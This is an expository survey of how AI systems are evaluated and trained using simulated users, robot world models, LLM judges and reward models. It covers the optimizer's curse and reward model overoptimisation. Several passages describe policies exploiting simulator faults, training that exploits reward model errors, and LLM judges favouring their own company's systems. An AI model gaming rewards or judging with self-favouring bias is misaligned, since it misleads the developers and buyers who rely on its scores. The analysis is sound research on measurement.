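Newer studies compare real people with language models that play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customers' requests. The simulated customers varied less than the people and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. The study also examined language models as judges, and they tended to rate the conversations more favourably than people did.

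*Lost in Simulation* (2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which language model simulated the customers. Simulated customers made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They worked least well as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

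The first study used the same agent throughout, so it doesn't show whether simulated customers rank agents correctly. But simulated customers who cooperate too much could easily change a ranking. Suppose one agent asks for any missing details and succeeds with 70% of customers. Another never asks, and succeeds with 80% of customers who give all the details at the start but only 40% of the rest. If 90% of simulated customers give all the details, the second agent leads by 76% to 70%. If only half of real customers do, the second agent's overall success rate is 60%, so the first agent is better.

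The same fault would also harm training, because an agent that practises on cooperative customers seldom has to deal with any other kind.

### How to test a robot in a generated video

Real robot trials are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. A world model can replace many of these trials by generating video of what would happen.

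The evaluator starts with a real image of the scene, from which the robot's policy chooses a short series of movements. The world model generates the images that should follow from those movements, and the policy uses them to choose its next movements. These rounds repeat until the task ends. A person or another program then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a full run took 20 to 30 rounds, so an early mistake, such as a cup that disappears, could spoil the rest of the run.

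Ma and colleagues studied seven world models and 324,000 generated video segments, many from teams in a public challenge. People compared each full run with a real one and scored it from 0 to 3. A run with the right outcome but distorted objects got 2 points, while a clear, stable video with the wrong outcome got 1. The world models that worked best for evaluation were those that kept responding correctly to the robot's movements over a long run, and they did not always produce the most realistic images.

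Realistic video is not a reliable sign that a world model is good for other uses either. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 measures of video quality into one score. The score correlated at 0.83 with human ratings, but at only 0.60 with a world model's value as a source of training data and 0.36 with its success in planning a robot's actions.

### Which simulators rank policies correctly?

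The strongest evidence comes from comparisons with real robots. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of six real scenes. An ordinary physics engine calculates the movements, so PolaRiS is not a world model in the sense used here. Its images come from a reconstruction that a user makes by filming the scene for a few minutes.

Jain and colleagues tested four policies with 20 real trials and 50 simulated ones per scene. The correlation between simulated and real performance averaged 0.9 and was at least 0.81 in every scene, though a correlation over four policies is very uncertain. Two other measures were worse at predicting real performance. A policy's accuracy in predicting the movements in recorded demonstrations was a poor guide to how well it controlled a real robot. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, nearly all the policies scored between 90%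 and 95%, although their real performance ranged from poor to good.

PolaRiS could not rank policies accurately at first, because the policies reacted differently to small visual differences between the simulator and reality. Jain and colleagues gave each policy a little extra training, which included about 350 demonstrations from 15 other simulated scenes. This reduced an error that varied between policies, much as practising a test's format beforehand does for language models. Too much of this training weakened the correlation between simulated and real results. Demonstrations of the test tasks helped slightly less than demonstrations of other tasks in the same scenes, so the best training for performing a task in the simulator was not the best for comparing policies fairly.

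The same study tested Ctrl-World, a learned world model that often generated impossible events when the robot touched an object. It ranked the policies wrongly, with a mean maximum rank violation of 0.22. However, *BWM* reports a comparison of six world models, using the test devised by Shang and colleagues, in which Ctrl-World did best. Its correlation was 0.986, and the lowest was 0.483, for Cosmos-Predict 2.5.

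That comparison used another simulator, RoboTwin, as the reference instead of real robots. The candidates were five versions of one policy, trained on between 10% and 100% of the same data. Such versions are probably easier to rank than policies of different designs. Shang and colleagues found that both Ctrl-World and Cosmos consistently overestimated success. Results for other world models can also depend on the test. *RoboScape* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.953 for its own world model on an object-lifting task, again with a simulator as the reference, but the same model reached only 0.863 in the RoboTwin comparison.

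*PrimeSim* also used a simulator, LIBERO, as the reference for its eight-policy comparison. The paper's own world model ranked all eight policies correctly, and its estimates of their success rates were off by an average of 2.8 points. The competing model underestimated the success rates of the best three by 12 to 18 points.

*WoVR+* (2026) compared its world model with real robots and found a correlation of 0.97. But the six data points came from two policies on three tasks, so the correlation may mostly reflect which tasks were hard. Only three pairs of data points compare the two policies on the same task.

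### The same simulators in both uses

A few studies allow a direct comparison between using simulators for training and for evaluation. In *BWM*, four world models each generated 40 example runs for each of six tasks, such as folding a towel and opening a drawer. A policy trained on these examples and 50 real ones then attempted each task 25 times on a real robot. The world models also predicted how often a policy trained only on the real examples would succeed.

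| World model | Real success after training with its examples | Average error when predicting success |
|---|---|---|
| BWM | 71.0% | 14.7 points |
| Ctrl-World | 53.3% | 28.0 points |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 52.0% | 42.0 points |
| WorldGym | 46.7% | 36.7 points |

With real examples alone, the policy succeeded 50.7% of the time. BWM ranked first for both training and evaluation, and the two rankings differed only in the order of Cosmos and WorldGym. This suggests that a better simulator may be better for both, but the evaluation covered a single policy. It measured how accurately each world model predicted that policy's success on different tasks, so it didn't test whether the models could distinguish a good policy from a bad one.

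A second comparison combines two sources. *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained policies by trial and error inside seven world models and tested them in RoboTwin. Four of those world models also appear in the five-policy comparison. The table gives average success on two tasks, pressing a bell and adjusting a bottle, for two ways of rewarding the policies in training. One used a scorer trained on RoboTwin images, and the other used a general system that interprets images and text.

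| World model | Correlation as an evaluator | Success after training with the trained scorer | Success after training with the general system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 0.986 | 70.1% | 65.9% |
| RoboScape | 0.863 | 64.7% | 57.4% |
| IRASim | 0.658 | 57.2% | 56.3% |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 0.483 | 65.4% | 56.3% |

Of these four world models, Ctrl-World was best for both training and evaluation. But Cosmos, by far the worst evaluator, came second for training with the trained scorer, raising the policy's success rate by 16 points from 49.4%. A simulator that ranks policies poorly can therefore still help improve one.

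The order of the other three is less certain, because Jin and colleagues trained one policy in each setting and reported its best result, and Cosmos and RoboScape differed by less than a point. They also adapted the world models to the two tasks, while the evaluation test used versions adapted to 50 tasks.

Both columns of training results come from a simulator, but Jin and colleagues also ran a small test on a real robot. In ten attempts at lifting a bottle, policies averaged 30% progress after training in Ctrl-World, 25% after training in another world model, WoVR, and 10% without that training.

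In *PrimeSim*, a policy trained entirely inside the world model improved from 61.7% to 73.2% in LIBERO. The world model's estimates were 60.1% before training and 71.9% after, so in this case it remained an accurate evaluator of the policy it had helped train. The training was deliberately short, and longer training might have led the policy to behave in ways the world model was less able to predict.

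In planning, a related use, the robot tries out possible actions in the simulator before it moves. *Beckmann World Models* (2026), whose world model is unrelated to BWM, tested both evaluation and planning on pushing a T-shaped block into position. When its model and a rival, DriftWorld, were both trained locally, its model's error in evaluating seven policies was about a third of DriftWorld's. Most of this gain in accuracy made little difference to the choice of actions in planning, where the overlap between the block and its target rose only from 0.709 to 0.721.

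### Why the uses diverge

Training and evaluation depend on different comparisons. Jin and colleagues and *PrimeSim* both train with a method called GRPO, in which a policy attempts the same task several times from the same starting point. If run i gets a score of q_i, the method calculates

(q_i − q̄)/s,

where q̄ is the average score of the group and s its standard deviation. Training makes the actions in runs with a positive result more likely, and those in runs with a negative result less likely.

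Suppose four runs deserve progress scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but the simulator adds 0.15 to each. The average also rises by 0.15, so the formula gives the same four results and the policy learns the same thing. Now suppose the simulator adds 0.15 only for policies that move smoothly. A developer could still train either a smooth policy or a jerky one in it. But if the smooth policy's true average is 0.50 and the jerky one's is 0.60, the simulator gives the smooth policy 0.65 and wrongly ranks it first. This kind of training works as long as the errors are about the same for every run in a group, but evaluation requires them to be about the same for every policy.

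A simulator can also be good for evaluation but useless for training. For example, a simulator could report the right success rate for every policy but choose at random which runs to count as successes. Given enough runs, it would rank all policies correctly, but it would reward good and bad actions alike.

A policy trained by imitation can learn from a simulator that shows only successful runs, provided that the movements are right, but a simulator used for evaluation must also simulate failures. In the real-robot tests in *BWM*, the policy pushed a ball to its target in 32% of trials. A version of BWM trained only on successful runs predicted 96%, and a version also trained on failures predicted 36%. Across the six tasks, adding failures to the training data reduced the average error from 36.7 to 14.7 points and raised the correlation with real success from 0.16 to 0.91.

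The version without failures overstated success by 64 points on the ball task but by 36 points on the two tasks where the robot did best. If such a simulator also inflates scores more for weak policies than for strong ones, it will make good and bad policies look more alike than they are.

To evaluate one fixed policy, a simulator has to be accurate only about the situations that policy reaches. Training changes those situations, because the policy keeps trying new actions. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) measured the effect in ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments. As the policy trained, the share of steps whose results a fixed world model predicted exactly fell from 81% to 68%. For a world model updated throughout training, the share stayed between 84% and 86%. The updated model also predicted about three-quarters of the steps that ended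 a game, compared with about half for the fixed one.

Evaluation has the same problem when a new candidate behaves differently from the old ones. A survey of video models, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a fault in the simulator. A high correlation across five versions of one policy is little evidence that the simulator will rank such a candidate correctly.

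Updating the simulator helps with training but can make evaluation harder. If a developer tests an early policy in the original simulator and a later one in the updated version, some of the difference between their scores may come from the update. Running both policies in the same version avoids this. A few real trials of each can then show whether the simulator's errors favour one of them.

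## Do accurate judges and reward models also rank AI systems well?

A firm may use an LLM judge to check a single answer before sending it to a customer, or it may average the judge's grades over many answers from each system to decide which system to buy. Researchers usually test judges on single answers or pairs of answers, but a judge that does well on such a test can rank systems worse than a mediocre one does.

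### Even and uneven errors

Let p be the share of a system's answers that are good. Suppose the judge passes good answers at rate t and bad ones at rate f, whichever system wrote them. The system's average grade is then

tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p.

If t is greater than f, the average rises with p, so with enough answers the judge will rank the systems correctly. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.3, the judge misgrades about one answer in four, but systems with true success rates of 60% and 50% still get average scores of 0.60 and 0.55.

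These errors still shrink the measured gap between the systems from 10 points to 5, so the judge needs about four times as many answers as a perfect grader to be equally reliable. With 100 answers from each system, the judge scores the worse one higher about 24% of the time, compared with 8% for a perfect grader. With 2,000 answers from each, this almost never happens.

If the judge instead passes 45% of bad answers from the second system alone, that system scores 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.625 and wins. Any rate above 40% would reverse the order, and grading more answers would make the wrong ranking more likely.

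| Judge | Verdicts that are right | Score of the 60% system | Score of the 50% system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones | 76% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Same, but passes 45% of the second system's bad answers | 72% | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| Same, but passes 45% of the first system's bad answers | 73% | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Passes 95% of good answers, 5% of the first system's bad ones and 25% of the second's | 90% | 0.59 | 0.60 |

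The last judge is the most accurate of the four but ranks the systems wrongly. The third judge is also biased, but it favours the better system, so it ranks them correctly and overstates the gap between them.

### Two grades or three

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *LLMs Judging LLMs*. They call a judge constant if its chances of making each kind of error are the same for every system. With two grades, the scores of one constant judge that does better than chance are enough to recover the true ranking, even if its error rates are unknown. If judges are constant except when they grade their own answers, two such judges and at least four candidates are enough.

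With three or more grades, a judge whose error rates are the same for every system is no longer guaranteed to rank them correctly. For example, suppose answers deserve 1, 2 or 3 points. All of system X's answers deserve 2. Of system Y's answers, 40% deserve 1 and 60% deserve 3, so Y is better, with an average of 2.2. The judge grades the best and worst answers correctly but gives 3 points to 60% of the answers that deserve 2, whichever system wrote them. X's average rises to 2.6 while Y's stays at 2.2, so the judge ranks X above Y.

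Nobody could detect this from the grades, because a perfect judge would also give 40% twos and 60% threes to a system that had earned them. With two grades, a constant judge can only shrink the scale, which affects every system alike. A third grade lets it stretch one step and shrink the other, which favours systems with many middling answers.

Vossler and colleagues also tested how much rankings on five benchmarks depend on constancy by re-estimating each ranking while letting the judges' errors vary more and more between systems. On three benchmarks, including the science test GPQA, the rank correlation with the original ranking stayed above 0.95. It fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, where the systems were close together, and to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

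The usual error bars account only for chance in the sample of questions and ignore uncertainty about the judges. On MMLU-Pro, 95% intervals of this kind contained the true rank of only 47% of the systems. Intervals that also accounted for uncertainty about the judges were wider, but they contained all of the true ranks.

### How well judges rank in practice

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of judges as rankers. Its 48 judges are eight reward models and ten language models, each of the latter tested with four kinds of instructions. A reward model is a program that gives an answer a numerical score, usually for training. Each judge graded 63 systems' answers to the same 500 requests, and the researchers compared each judge's ranking of the systems with Chatbot Arena's ranking from human votes.

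The best judge had a Kendall correlation of 0.83 with the human ranking, so it put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the right order. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, as did GPT-4o, a much larger commercial system. The judges placed in a different order on RewardBench, which tests how often a judge or reward model prefers the better of two answers. Besides the difference between the tasks, Gera and colleagues give two possible reasons. They worded their instructions differently, and some developers may have tuned their reward models to RewardBench.

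The judges' instructions mattered almost as much as the choice of language model. Judges ranked systems better when they gave a score out of 100 or chose one of five labels than when they compared each answer with a fixed reference answer. This is compatible with the theorem about three grades, which concerns what the grades can guarantee. A finer scale also gives more information about each answer, which may matter more in practice than the guarantee.

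Some judges exaggerated the differences between systems. Where people preferred the stronger system in about 80% of comparisons, a judge based on Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it in more than 90%. The ranking stays the same, but a buyer relying on this judge to decide whether the stronger system is worth a higher price would overestimate its advantage.

The correlation of 0.83 also covers 63 systems of very different quality, many of which are easy to tell apart. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) object in *The Progress Illusion* that such tests differ substantially from how developers use judges, and propose testing judges on systems closer in capability.

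### Poor labels and good rankings of search engines

The gap between judging individual items accurately and ranking systems accurately is clearest in tests of search engines. People label some of the documents for each query as relevant or irrelevant, and researchers commonly treat every unlabelled document as irrelevant. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule on data from a 2020 contest by hiding all but 256 human labels per query. The rule's agreement with the human labels was −0.34, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Yet when the rule's labels were used to rank the search engines by the share of relevant documents in their top 50 results, the ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the human one.

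Worthless labels cannot rank systems on their own, because a judge that calls everything irrelevant has t = f = 0 and gives every system the same score. The information in the ranking came from the human labels that remained. On a measure that covers only the top ten results and gives most weight to the first few, the correlation was just 0.33.

The LLM judges in the same study are better evidence. With the same instructions, Ministral-3's agreement with the human labels was 0.33 and Qwen3-Next's was 0.53, but both ranked the search engines equally well, with a correlation of 0.87 for the share of relevant documents in the top ten. Gienapp and colleagues explain that LLM judges call too many documents relevant but do so for all systems alike. This means that f in the formula is high but roughly constant.

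More accurate labels still helped. Small classifiers, each trained on one person's labels for one query, reached agreements of 0.81 to 0.88. For the top 50 results, their rankings correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with the human ranking, compared with at most 0.90 for the LLM judges.

The leniency is not always the same for every system. Balog and colleagues found that LLM judges overrated search methods that used language models. On the 2019 data, an artificial system with the best possible ordering scored 0.892 under human labels, and a method based on Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.747. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, the artificial system scored 0.864 and the Flash-based method ranked above it, at 0.947.

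This probably happens because the search method and the judge make similar mistakes. The method then puts at the top the same irrelevant documents that the judge wrongly passes, which raises f for that method alone. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* gives an extreme example using BM25, a classic method that ranks documents by keywords. If evaluators defined the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results, BM25 would get a perfect score. A bias toward machine-written text does not explain the artificial system's score, which hardly changed when a language model rewrote all the documents.

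### Five judges and nine systems

Han and Kim registered their hypotheses before analysing the verdicts of five judges. Each judge compared the same 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems, and saw each pair in both orders. Each pair had a vote from a Chatbot Arena user. Han and Kim expected the judges to disagree with many individual votes but still to rank the systems much as people did. They predicted a median Kendall correlation above 0.8 between the judges' rankings and the human ranking, but the median was 0.667.

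The table gives agreement with single votes as Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The last column covers the 23 pairs of systems for which the human votes showed a statistically significant preference.

| Judge | Agreement with single votes | Rank correlation | Correct conclusions, out of those the judge reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.889 | 22 of 23 |
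| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.889 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.667 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.667 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.167 | 7 of 14 |

A judge can disagree with many individual votes and still rank systems well, as the first two judges did. Part of the disagreement is probably noise in the votes, since each is one user's opinion. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which, even when twelve judges all chose the same answer, the user agreed only 60.6% of the time. But the judges that agreed more with individual votes also ranked the systems better.

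The judges also differed in how they treated Anthropic's systems. When comparing them with other companies' systems, Luna scored Anthropic's 0.245 higher than users did, on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet judges also favoured the company's systems and ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while human votes ranked it seventh. Haiku, another Anthropic model, scored the company's systems lower than users did. The largest judges were not the closest to users, which may mean that they apply different standards, not worse ones. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its result may not reflect what it can do.

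More verdicts helped little when a judge was biased. Flash-Lite and Haiku needed only 25 verdicts per pair of systems to match the human preference reliably on 22 of the 23 pairs. Luna did not match it reliably on 16 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

Evaluators without human votes often check one judge against another from a different company. Haiku and Luna reached the same conclusion on eight of the 23 pairs and were right about seven of them, while Luna alone was right about seven out of 14. But requiring both judges to agree left the other 15 pairs undecided, and Haiku alone was right about 22 of the 23. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs and were both wrong about one. A second judge can reveal that the first is bad, but agreement between two judges doesn't prove them right.

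### Pooling unequal judges

Another approach is to combine many judges and give more weight to the better ones. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model for this purpose. They set the probability that judge k prefers A to B at

1/(1 + e^−γ_k(s_A − s_B)),

where s is a system's score and γ_k is the judge's sensitivity to differences in quality. A judge with γ_k near zero is almost tossing a coin. The ordinary model assumes that all judges are equally sensitive, so it is misspecified when they are not.

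This can change the order. Suppose A is slightly better than B, and both are much better than C. A sensitive judge compares B with C and prefers B 90% of the time, while an insensitive judge compares A with C and prefers A only 55% of the time. If A and B rarely meet, the ordinary model will rank B above A, and more comparisons in the same proportions will reduce its uncertainty without correcting the order. In simulations, the ordinary model's 95% intervals contained the true scores less and less often as the number of comparisons grew, while the extended model's intervals remained accurate.

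The extended model can estimate each judge's sensitivity without human labels, but it assumes that all judges share the same underlying quality ranking and differ only in how sensitive they are to differences in quality. A judge that favours one company's systems breaks that assumption. If most of the judges share a bias, the method may give the most weight to those that show it most consistently.

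### Picking the best answer

A developer can also have a system write several answers to a question and let a judge pick one. Averaging over many questions doesn't make each pick more accurate. If the judge with t = 0.8 and f = 0.3 grades one good answer and one bad one independently and breaks ties at random, it picks the good answer with probability 0.5 + (t − f)/2 = 0.75. The same judge would rank the two systems correctly more than 99.9% of the time with 2,000 answers from each.

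*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found this contrast on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. All the large judges consistently identified the better of two systems. But when a judge chose between the two systems' answers to each question, the chosen answers were on average less than 1 percentage point more accurate than those of the better system alone. Having the judge solve the problem too and taking a majority vote of the three answers usually worked at least as well.

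The judges were biased in a way that helps ranking. When only one of the two answers was correct, they usually chose it if it came from the stronger system, but some judges chose it less than 20% of the time if it came from the weaker one. This bias, which the third judge in the first table also has, widens the gap between the systems. The researchers suspect that the judges respond partly to style, because simple patterns of word choice and grammar could predict 70% to 75% of their decisions. If so, a weak system that writes like a strong one could rank too high.

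Style is less useful when all the answers come from one system. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents JETTS, a benchmark that tests ten judges on such answers. For each question, the judge picks from ten answers, including the system's default answer. A judge scores 0 if its picks are on average as good as the default answers, and 1 if it always picks the best answer.

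| Judge | Score for picking answers |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic, 70 billion parameters | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge, 70 billion parameters | 0.171 |
| Best reward model tested | 0.113 |
| Skywork-Critic, 8 billion parameters | 0.039 |
| Random choice | −0.193 |

On RewardBench, the smaller Skywork-Critic is only about 4 points less accurate than the larger one, so a developer might reasonably choose it to save money. But most of the benefit disappears when the smaller model has to choose among answers from a single system. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because RewardBench pairs answers from different systems, so a judge can often recognise the better one by its formatting or style.

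The judges helped most on instruction-following tasks and generally made programming results worse. On two mathematics tests, no judge reliably beat taking the system's most common final answer. Having the systems revise their answers using the judges' criticism did not help either. In the examples the researchers read, the judges often praised a wrong answer for being easy to follow or criticised minor points of style in a correct one.

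### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

In training, a system writes answers, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. Accuracy does not measure how far apart the scores are, but the speed of training depends on those gaps.

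Suppose a system gives three answers equally often. One reward model ranks them correctly, scoring them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 from worst to best. Another scores them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9, which puts one of the three pairs in the wrong order. In the simplest training methods, the push towards an answer is proportional to its score minus the average. For the best answer, that difference is 0.01 with the first reward model and 0.43 with the second, so the less accurate model gives a push about 43 times as strong. This can happen even if the first model's scores range from 0 to 1 overall, because most of that range may be taken up by answers this system almost never gives.

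*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen at almost any level of accuracy. Let V be the variance of a reward model's scores for a system's answers to the same prompt, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to improve the system by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), so if V is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. GRPO, the method described in the previous section, divides by the standard deviation of each group of scores, which would cancel the difference in the example. The theorem covers training without that step, but the researchers report that its implications also hold for GRPO.

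An experiment tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a reward model called ArmoRM standing in for human preferences and supplying the true reward. Five trained reward models ordered 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own answers correctly. A sixth, made by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order, was 100% accurate, but its variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. The true reward rose much more slowly when Pythia was trained with the sixth than with the less accurate ones. For roughly the first two passes through the data, training with one of the less accurate models even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself.

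Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass correlated at 0.83 with the variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the system's own answers. The negative correlation depends on the squeezed reward model, which the researchers built to separate the two properties. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy also matters more in longer training, when a system may learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

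Choosing the best of several finished answers depends only on the order of their scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this task. The same reward model can still work poorly for training another model.

The best reward model for training also depends on the system being trained. Razin and colleagues used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several versions of Pythia and Llama 3.2. No single reward model was best for all of them. The scores from the reward model ranked lowest on RewardBench had the highest variance for every system. Training with it raised those scores the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much. A leaderboard that gives each reward model one score cannot show which will work best for a particular system. A developer can measure the variance before training by having the system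 answer each of a few hundred prompts several times and scoring the answers. Measuring accuracy on those answers takes longer because people have to compare them.

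## What happens when the model is also used to improve the candidates?

After choosing a reward model, a developer trains a system with it. If the same reward model then grades the result, the grade is no longer an independent check, because training has pushed the system towards whatever earns a high score. Picking the highest-scoring candidate has a milder version of the same effect, even without training.

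### The winner's score is too high

Suppose a buyer tests ten AI systems on 100 random tasks each, and every system has a true success rate of 60%. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points. The ten scores will average about 60%, but the buyer looks at the highest one, which is highest only by luck. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, or about 67.5%.

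*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, which occurs even when the individual scores are unbiased. With three equally good options, the winner looks 0.85 standard deviations better than it is. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) gives a figure of about two for 30 options. The overestimate then grows slowly, to 2.5 for 100 options and 3.2 for 1,000.

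The curse is weaker when one option is clearly the best. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are equally spaced. If the spacing is one standard deviation of the error, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average, and the best option wins 73% of the time. If the spacing is three standard deviations, the average excess falls to 0.07 standard deviations and the best option wins 98% of the time.

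When all the scores are equally reliable, the top scorer is still the best choice, so the curse does no harm to a buyer who only has to pick one system. But it will often lead a buyer who requires a 65% success rate to accept a system that succeeds on only 60% of tasks.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to correct each score before using it. Suppose the candidates' true scores vary around an average μ with variance σ_t², and the errors have variance σ_e². If both follow bell curves, the expected true score of a candidate that scores m is

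μ + (m − μ) × σ_t²/(σ_t² + σ_e²).

If true quality varies as much as the error, the fraction is one half, so on average the winner's true quality is above the mean by half as much as its score is. With an average of 60% and standard deviations of 5 points for both quality and error, the highest-scoring of ten systems will on average score about 71% and have a true success rate of about 65%. That is 5 points better than a random pick, though the truly best of the ten would average about 68%.

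The correction can also change the ranking when some scores are more reliable than others. With the same spread of quality, a system that scores 70% on 25 tasks has an expected success rate of about 62%. One that scores 66% on 400 tasks has an expected rate of about 65%, so it is the better choice. But to make the correction, the buyer needs a reasonable estimate of how much the candidates' true quality varies.

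### When extreme errors are common

Half of the winner's excess score reflects real quality only because very large errors are rare under a bell curve. Suppose a candidate scores 10 standard deviations above average. If both quality and error follow bell curves, a quality of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as average quality with an error of 10, so a very high score is good evidence of high quality.

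Now suppose the probability of an error of size x falls only in proportion to 1/x³. Average quality with an error of 10 is then about 34,000 times as likely as an even split. This error distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two results about the average quality of candidates that score above a threshold, assuming that error is independent of quality. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, raising the threshold eventually brings the average back down to that of a random pick. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases the average without limit.

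A success rate can't have a heavy tail, because it never exceeds 100%, but a faulty grader can have a similar effect. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers a fault that gives it full marks whatever its quality, and no other candidate gets full marks. A buyer who picks the highest-scoring of ten candidates will pick one that triggered the fault about 1% of the time. A developer who generates 10,000 candidates and keeps the highest-scoring will almost always pick one, and it will be no better, on average, than a candidate chosen at random.

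Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found that their scores mostly looked like bell curves, which suggests light-tailed errors. They warn that the errors probably aren't independent of quality, and that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

### Training looks for the errors

Selecting among existing candidates can only expose errors in the model that one of those candidates happens to trigger. Training against the model's score creates new candidates and changes them in whatever way raises the score, even where the score is wrong.

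Suppose B's developer trains it to do better on the benchmark, where 80% of tasks are easy, and each training step raises its score by 2 points on easy tasks and lowers it by 3 points on hard ones. Each step raises the benchmark score by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 point. In real use, where 30% of tasks are easy, it lowers the success rate by 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5 points. After five steps, B scores 0.83 and overtakes A on the benchmark, but its success rate in real use has fallen from 0.605 to 0.53. The benchmark's mix of tasks was wrong from the start, but training has increased its error for B from 0.175 to 0.30.

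People often describe such cases with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording of the law is too sweeping: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If each step had instead added 2 points on easy tasks and 1 on hard ones, the same training would have improved B in real use as well.

Developers usually try to prevent the damage by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained system's behaviour and the original's. A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, so developers hope that a system that stays close to the original will still be scored accurately. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the scores are heavy-tailed. For example, suppose the original system has a one-in-a-trillion chance of giving an answer that scores a million. Training that raises this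 chance to one in 100,000 adds 10 to the average score, but the divergence is only about 0.00015, so the penalty would be tiny. The answers would be no better than before.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimise a language model against an imperfect reward model. They needed more judgments than they could collect from people, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human preferences. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the answer the proxy scored highest out of n.

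The gold-standard score rose at first and then fell as they continued to optimise against the proxy, which they called overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the divergence from the original system, the curve for reinforcement learning is

R = d(α − β log d),

where R is the gain in true reward, and α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. R is highest when log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero when log d = α/β. A developer who goes on until the divergence is about 7.4 times its best value therefore loses the entire gain.

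*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern as these 2022 experiments in newer methods, which train a system directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's verdicts as the true reward, the same formula fitted well, although a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

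Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much the data behind a reward model limit the gain. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that the gain is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the data and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The proof uses the fact that M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, about 2pM of which suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the developer can at best choose the best of those 2pM. The best of n draws from a bell curve grows roughly like √(2 log n), which is also why the optimizer's curse grows so slowly.

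More data therefore helps less and less. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by about 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and much smaller ones as proxies. The best gain from picking among up to 8,192 answers closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but the square root of M fitted much worse.

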